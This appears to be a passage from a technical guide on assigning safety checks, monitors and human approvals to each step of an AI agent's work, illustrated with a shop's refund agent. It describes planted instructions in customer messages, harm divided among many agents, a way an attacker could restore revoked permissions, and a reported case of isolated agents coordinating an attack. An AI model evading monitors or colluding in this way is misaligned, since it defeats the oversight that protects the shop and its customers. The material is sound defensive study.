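In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to decide whether to continue, ask the user or stop. They labelled three points in each harmful run: when the risk first becomes visible, when an action breaks the policy, and the last step where intervening can prevent the harm. For a refund, these might be a customer's request to use a new card, the agent's change to the order, and the payment call. Training rewarded the monitor for continuing before the risk was visible, favoured asking while a question could still help, and rewarded stopping at the last chance to prevent the harm.

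The table shows results on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. An early intervention counts as preventing the harm in these results, but not in the Oxford team's measure of timing.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time (%) | Safe runs interrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6 | 20.0 |
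| StepGuard | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2 | 58.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7 | 65.3 |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, both built to judge whole trajectories, missed the least harm but interrupted most of the safe runs. The two StepSafe versions did better overall than StepGuard. However, Gu and colleagues were testing their own system, and a language model had labelled the points where harm became unavoidable.

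In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how soon monitors flag coding agents that depart from their assigned task. Their final test had 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones. A general model that judged each step in context caught 95.4 percent of the harmful runs and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. A set of 847 fixed text patterns caught 86.1 percent of the harmful runs but flagged 77.8 percent of the harmless ones.

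The model raised 89 percent of its detections at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, compared with 23 percent for the patterns and the 24 percent that choosing steps at random would have given. Even a three-step delay can be too long for a refund, because the money may leave at the first harmful step. However, among detections that didn't come early, the typical one was at the harmful step, and the monitor judged each action before it ran.

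Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuitable for real-time oversight. That conclusion doesn't apply to every fixed rule, because the patterns matched code that also appears in ordinary work, while the refund counter measures exactly what the shop wants to limit.

### False alarms in long runs

A monitor that judges every step needs a much lower false alarm rate per check in long runs, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 10 percent of harmless runs requires a rate below about 1.7 percent per check with six checks, and below about 0.035 percent with 300. Short test runs may therefore be a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in a run that lasts for days.

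*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar problem in a test on written reasoning rather than agents' actions. One model that judged every step flagged about 82 percent of the error-free records and exactly located the first error in only 28 percent of the faulty ones.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on how rare harmful runs are. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1 percent of runs were harmful, about 60 percent of their model's alerts would be genuine. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean only about one alert in 60 was genuine. That many false alarms could cause the same fatigue as constant approval prompts.

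### Harm spread over several agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that reads only one agent's history can miss harm divided among many agents. If ten refund agents each paid $95 to the same account five times, each agent's history would show only $475 in refunds. A counter shared by all ten would still block the sixth payment, whichever agent requested it.

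## How to assign checks to each step

A counter shared by ten refund agents works because the shop knows what to limit and at which tool. It has to work out both for every other step. A practical order is to list what each action could do, remove any access the task doesn't need, and then choose checks for the access that remains.

### What each action could do

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides risk into how much harm an error would cause and how likely an error is. Harm depends on factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether someone can undo its changes. Errors become more likely with more autonomy, more complex tasks and more contact with outside systems.

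The table applies the main factors to the refund workflow.

| Step | Effect | Can the shop undo it? | Cost if wrong | Exposure to untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer's messages | None outside the run | Nothing to undo | Low by itself | High, since the customer wrote them |
| 2. Look up the order | None outside the run | Nothing to undo | The wrong order leads to a wrong refund | Low, unless it includes a delivery note |
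| 3. Look up the refund policy | None outside the run | Nothing to undo | An old policy leads to a wrong amount | None |
| 4. Issue the refund | Money leaves the shop | Rarely | The amount paid | Indirect, through the messages |
| 5. Update the order record | The record changes | Yes, if the shop keeps the old version | A false record may lead to a second refund | Indirect, through the messages |
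| 6. Email the customer | Text leaves the shop | No | A leak, or a promise the shop has to keep | Indirect, through the messages |

An action may be reversible only for a while. The shop can restore an old order record, but it can't recover money that someone has already paid out because of the false record.

Dayos, a company whose case study appears in the framework, scored each type of internal IT request on severity and reversibility, and also on whether a person could realistically review the action. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes.

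Sorting steps into tiers takes care, since Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier but permission changes in its highest. The case study reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it can't show whether the tiers are right.

### Removing access the task doesn't need

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA prefers access controls that make it impossible for the agent to call a tool, rather than instructions not to call it. Its rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

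In the refund workflow, the most useful change is to restrict what the tools accept. The refund tool currently accepts a card number. If it accepted only an order number and an amount, and the payment provider returned the money to the card that paid, a planted instruction to use another card couldn't take effect. Similarly, the email tool could send only to the address on the customer's account, and the update tool could change only the order's status. The shop would then no longer need to check card numbers or email addresses, because the agent couldn't supply them.

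Terminal 3, another company in the framework, describes a stricter version for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a separate secure environment, which blocks any action outside the authorisation. The agent receives only reference codes, so a planted message can't make it reveal a bank account number. A wrong salary could still go through if the total stayed under the cap.

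A sandbox can also replace many checks with one boundary. Suppose the agent writes scripts to total 50 refunds in a spreadsheet. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the spreadsheet and has no network connection, the agent could run 200 commands unchecked, and the shop would need to check only the total that leaves the sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* explains why such boundaries are stronger than instructions. Prompts, model training and the program that runs the agent loop influence what an agent tries to do, while the surrounding infrastructure limits what it can do. NVIDIA argues that the boundary must be in place before the agent starts, because a control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it. NVIDIA develops this kind of software, and the article doesn't measure how well such controls work.

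A boundary also enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a good one, and it can't determine whether the customer is owed $40.

### Choosing a rule, a classifier or a person

Fixed rules suit limits the shop can write down. A refund must not exceed the price paid, an order can have only one full refund, and an account can receive at most $500 without approval. A classifier suits the wording of the email, because no list of phrases could cover every promise the shop doesn't want to make. IMDA divides checks similarly, with fixed rules especially for higher-risk actions and models for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content.

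A person should decide when an error would be serious and requests are rare enough to read properly. A rough estimate of what one approval saves is:

average saving = chance that the refund is wrong × money lost × share of wrong refunds the person catches

Suppose 1 percent of proposed refunds are wrong, and each approval takes 20 seconds from an employee who costs $30 an hour, or about 17 cents. For a $40 refund, an employee who catches half the errors saves 20 cents on average, barely more than the approval costs. An employee who catches 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, saves about 5 cents, which is less than the approval costs. For a $400 refund, the first employee saves $2 on average and the second saves about 54 cents, so the approval is worthwhile with either employee.

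This leaves out harm other than lost money, and it ignores that reviewers become less attentive when requests are frequent. If ten refunds a day exceed $100, an employee can spend two minutes on each, but doing the same for all 200 of a day's refunds would take nearly seven hours.

### The refund workflow, step by step

| Step | Access that remains | Check | If the check finds a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
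| 1. Read the customer's messages | Messages about this complaint | A classifier scans the result for instructions to the agent | The employee reads the messages |
| 2. Look up the order | This customer's orders, without card numbers or delivery notes | None | – |
| 3. Look up the refund policy | The current version, read only | None | – |
| 4. Issue the refund | An order number and an amount | Rules on the customer, the price, earlier refunds and the account's total, then the employee if the refund is above $100 | The agent can correct the amount once, and the employee decides on refunds over the account limit |
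| 5. Update the order record | The status only, with the old version kept | A rule requires a matching payment before "refunded" | The record stays unchanged and the employee gets an alert |
| 6. Email the customer | The address on the account | A classifier looks for other customers' data and unsupported promises | The shop sends a standard confirmation |

The employee's request and the agent's final report still need checks, which brings the total to six check runs, the same as in the lean scheme, plus an approval for a large refund.

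Steps 2 and 3 have no checks because the tools limit what the agent receives. Restricting the agent to the current policy addresses a problem that Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, had with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave inaccurate answers when its source material included expired documents, so the company labelled documents by version and expiry date and gave the agent only current ones.

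The rule on earlier refunds should use the payment provider's records, not the shop's. If a run stops between steps 4 and 5, the refund has been paid but the shop's order record doesn't show it, so a rule that relied on that record would let the next run pay it again.

### After a denial or a timeout

The response to a denial should depend on whether the agent can fix the problem. If it asked for $400 instead of $40, it can correct the amount. If the account has reached its limit, the agent has nothing to correct, and trying again would only be an attempt to get around the limit. After three denials in a row, the run should end and the case should go to the employee.

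An unanswered approval request should count as a refusal. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. For the refund agent, this does little harm, because the customer gets the money a day late. The harm can be much greater elsewhere, and NVIDIA notes that systems that control physical equipment or must stay available may need to switch to a safer mode instead of stopping abruptly. The refund agent could similarly keep looking up orders and drafting emails while payments are on hold.

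### How the user's role changes the table

The next table compares three levels of involvement. In the middle column, the employee approves every refund, not just those above $100.

| Step | Employee approves every call | Employee approves only refunds | Employee only observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer's messages | Employee, then classifier on the result | Classifier | Classifier, and a flagged message ends the run |
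| 2. Look up the order | Employee | No check | No check |
| 3. Look up the refund policy | Employee | No check | No check |
| 4. Issue the refund | Rules, then employee | Rules, then employee | Rules, a $100 maximum and an hour's delay before payment |
| 5. Update the order record | Rule, then employee | Rule | Rule |
| 6. Email the customer | Classifier, then employee | Classifier | Standard text only |

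The first two columns have the same automated checks because an employee who approves every call may stop reading them closely. When the employee only observes, nobody is asked about a refund that meets every rule but that the shop would not want to pay. Tighter limits partly compensate for this.

The delay makes the observer's off-switch more useful. An agent could issue 50 refunds within minutes, but if each payment waits an hour, an observer who notices a strange pattern can still cancel them all. The delay only helps if someone is watching, and it makes customers wait longer.

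MSD, a pharmaceutical company, applies a similar principle to its own five levels of agent autonomy. According to its case study in the Singapore framework, the highest levels require more than monitoring, and the company is adding automatic policy enforcement before it enables those levels.

### SafeHarness: escalating uncertain calls

The shop's table fixes the checks for each step in advance. Lin and colleagues' SafeHarness system sets the level of scrutiny for each call during the run. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a model classifies calls with risk scores from 0.3 up to 0.7, on a scale of 0 to 1, as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

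Only the uncertain calls go to a third stage, where the model receives more context and decides whether each call came from the user's intent or from a planted instruction. If it finds a planted instruction, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the last saved state and reduces the agent's permissions.

Earlier events also affect how much scrutiny a call gets. If more than 30 percent of the last 20 actions involved a violation, every later call goes to the model, even if its score is low. The agent loses permissions in stages, starting with tools that destroy data, and regains one stage after five safe actions in a row. An attacker might restore a stage by having the agent make five harmless look-ups. NVIDIA advises using risk signals only to reduce an agent's authority.

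Restoring a saved state would also be risky in the refund workflow. It could return the order record to "unpaid" but couldn't recover the money, so the shop might pay twice.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 safety-critical tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. They ran each task once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack, including planted instructions in tool results and an invented conversation history. The table shows percentages for DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-reasoning mode. "Answered" means the agent gave a meaningful response, which could be a refusal.

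| Agent design | Unsafe runs, before → after | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Tasks answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2 → 28.7 | 49.2 → 26.4 | 95.3 → 94.3 |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0 → 26.3 | 39.4 → 20.2 | 86.5 → 77.9 |
| Agent that stores new skills | 62.0 → 39.2 | 60.9 → 38.0 | 95.3 → 95.1 |

More than a quarter of runs were still unsafe in every design. For the single agent, a safety policy in its instructions reduced unsafe runs from 51.2 to 40.7 percent, nearly half the improvement the full system achieved. The figures cover all of SafeHarness's defences together, so they don't show how much the escalation contributed.

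The tools were simulated, and GPT-4o-mini was both the checking model and the final grader, so any blind spots it has could make the system look better than it is. It is also unclear how many of the system's blocks were false alarms. SafeHarness blocked 174 actions in the single agent's 200 runs without attacks, but the benchmark includes many tasks an agent should refuse, and none of the reported measures separates correct blocks from mistaken ones.

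### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

SafeHarness resolves uncertain calls with another model judgment. That won't help if only the employee knows the missing fact, such as whether the shop wants to make an exception for a loyal customer. For each proposed action, the model in *SAFETY SENTRY* chooses whether to execute it, refuse it or ask the user.

The team labelled its data according to 14 patterns. The model should ask when a necessary detail is missing, the authority is unclear, the target is ambiguous, the agent hasn't checked the current state, or a single action would have a large irreversible effect. It should refuse actions such as stealing data or destroying audit records, whatever the user wants. In the shop, the model would probably issue a $40 refund on a verified order, but if a customer who had bought two kettles complained about "the kettle", it would ask which one.

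Most of the internal data came from agents working in real business software that the team ran itself, such as ticketing, team chat and health records systems. Examples from five public benchmarks brought the total to 9,203 records, of which 1,436 were for testing. Two language models labelled each record, and the team settled disagreements and audited the whole test set.

| Model | Correct decisions (%) | Harmful actions refused (%) | Safe actions that led to a needless question (%) | Actions executed when the model should have asked (%) |
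|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 92.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| Safety Sentry's base model, untrained | 52.0 | 56.1 | 23.0 | 47.0 |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because only it was trained on the team's labels. When to ask is partly a matter of policy, so a general model that followed a different policy would lose points wherever its decisions differed from those labels.

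A harder test used 198 records from an email system not included in training. Accuracy fell to 85.4 percent, still ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.8 percent. The share of safe actions that led to a needless question rose to 16.5 percent. At that rate, 50 harmless confirmation emails would lead to about eight needless questions.

An operator can make the model ask more or less often without retraining it or changing its refusals. The setting with the fewest combined errors varied by service. For a password manager, the model's ratio of "execute" to "ask" had to be at least 78 to 22 before it acted, while 38 to 62 was enough for support tickets. A shop could similarly choose a stricter setting for refunds than for order updates.

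The model also uses notes about the user's preferences, so the same action may need confirmation from a cautious user but not from one who has already approved such work. In a test with 100 cases, the share of actions wrongly executed without confirmation rose from 5.7 to 12.0 percent when the notes were conflicting or outdated. A refund limit should therefore be a fixed rule rather than a remembered preference.

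### Singapore's guidance on human checkpoints

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user has chosen to review. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this guidance would require two approvals per refund, one for the payment and one for the message to the customer, or 100 approvals for a run of 50 refunds.

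But the framework also says continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop's $100 threshold fits that approach. The shop's table doesn't cover the category of unusual behaviour, so it would treat a refund on a two-year-old order like any other. The shop could add a rule that sends refunds to the employee when the order is past the return period.

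Under the framework, approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the approver might have to write down a reason. For security-testing agents, OpenAI similarly recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. For a $240 refund, the employee might need the price paid, the customer's complaint and any earlier refunds, but not the agent's full log.

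IMDA suggests monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Since a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, the shop could occasionally insert a test refund that the employee should refuse.

### Testing the checks and keeping them current

Before the agent handles real money, the shop should try actions that its checks must block, such as a $400 refund for the kettle, a second refund on the same order, a sixth $95 refund to one account and a customer message with hidden instructions. It should also switch off the approval system and confirm that large refunds stop. After each test, the shop should check the payment provider's record to confirm that no money moved, because the agent's own log may be incomplete.

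Fixed rules need only a few test cases around each limit, such as refunds of $100 and $100.01, but classifiers need many more. If a classifier blocks all of *n* independent attacks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. Blocking all of 100 attacks is therefore consistent with a miss rate of 3 percent, and this estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested. The shop should also test refunds that must go through, to measure false alarms.

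IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes require a new review, because a small change to one agent can affect others. For the shop, these would include a new tool, a new model, a new data source and any change in what the employee approves. If the shop added a tool for issuing gift cards, for example, an agent that had reached the $500 refund limit could issue gift cards instead, unless the shop also counted them in the running total.

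### Actions nobody listed

The method depends on listing what could go wrong, but IMDA acknowledges that organisations can't anticipate every risk before deployment, so it recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously. It also suggests denying new actions by default when no approval policy covers them. The shop could instead send these actions to the employee for approval, which would allow more useful work but bring back some of the approval requests that the method removed.

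Denying actions by default can cause harmless tasks to fail. In Sankar and colleagues' second benchmark, missing permissions probably caused most of the steep drop in success on harmless tasks. The shop can reduce these failures over time by reviewing denied actions and adding rules to allow those that are harmless and common, though each new permission slightly expands what an attacker can do.

A default also applies only to actions the system recognises as new. Sending an email is on the shop's list, so an email promising a free $2,000 replacement would go to the classifier as if it were an ordinary confirmation. Restricting the agent to standard texts would prevent this, but customers with unusual problems would get less helpful replies.

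The defence works best when an agent has a few narrow tools, as the refund agent does. An agent that controls a whole computer can do almost anything a person could do with it through the same few operations, such as clicking and typing. Denying unlisted operations would therefore stop very little, and asking about every click would produce too many requests to read. For such an agent, the shop would have to rely more on limiting what the computer can reach.
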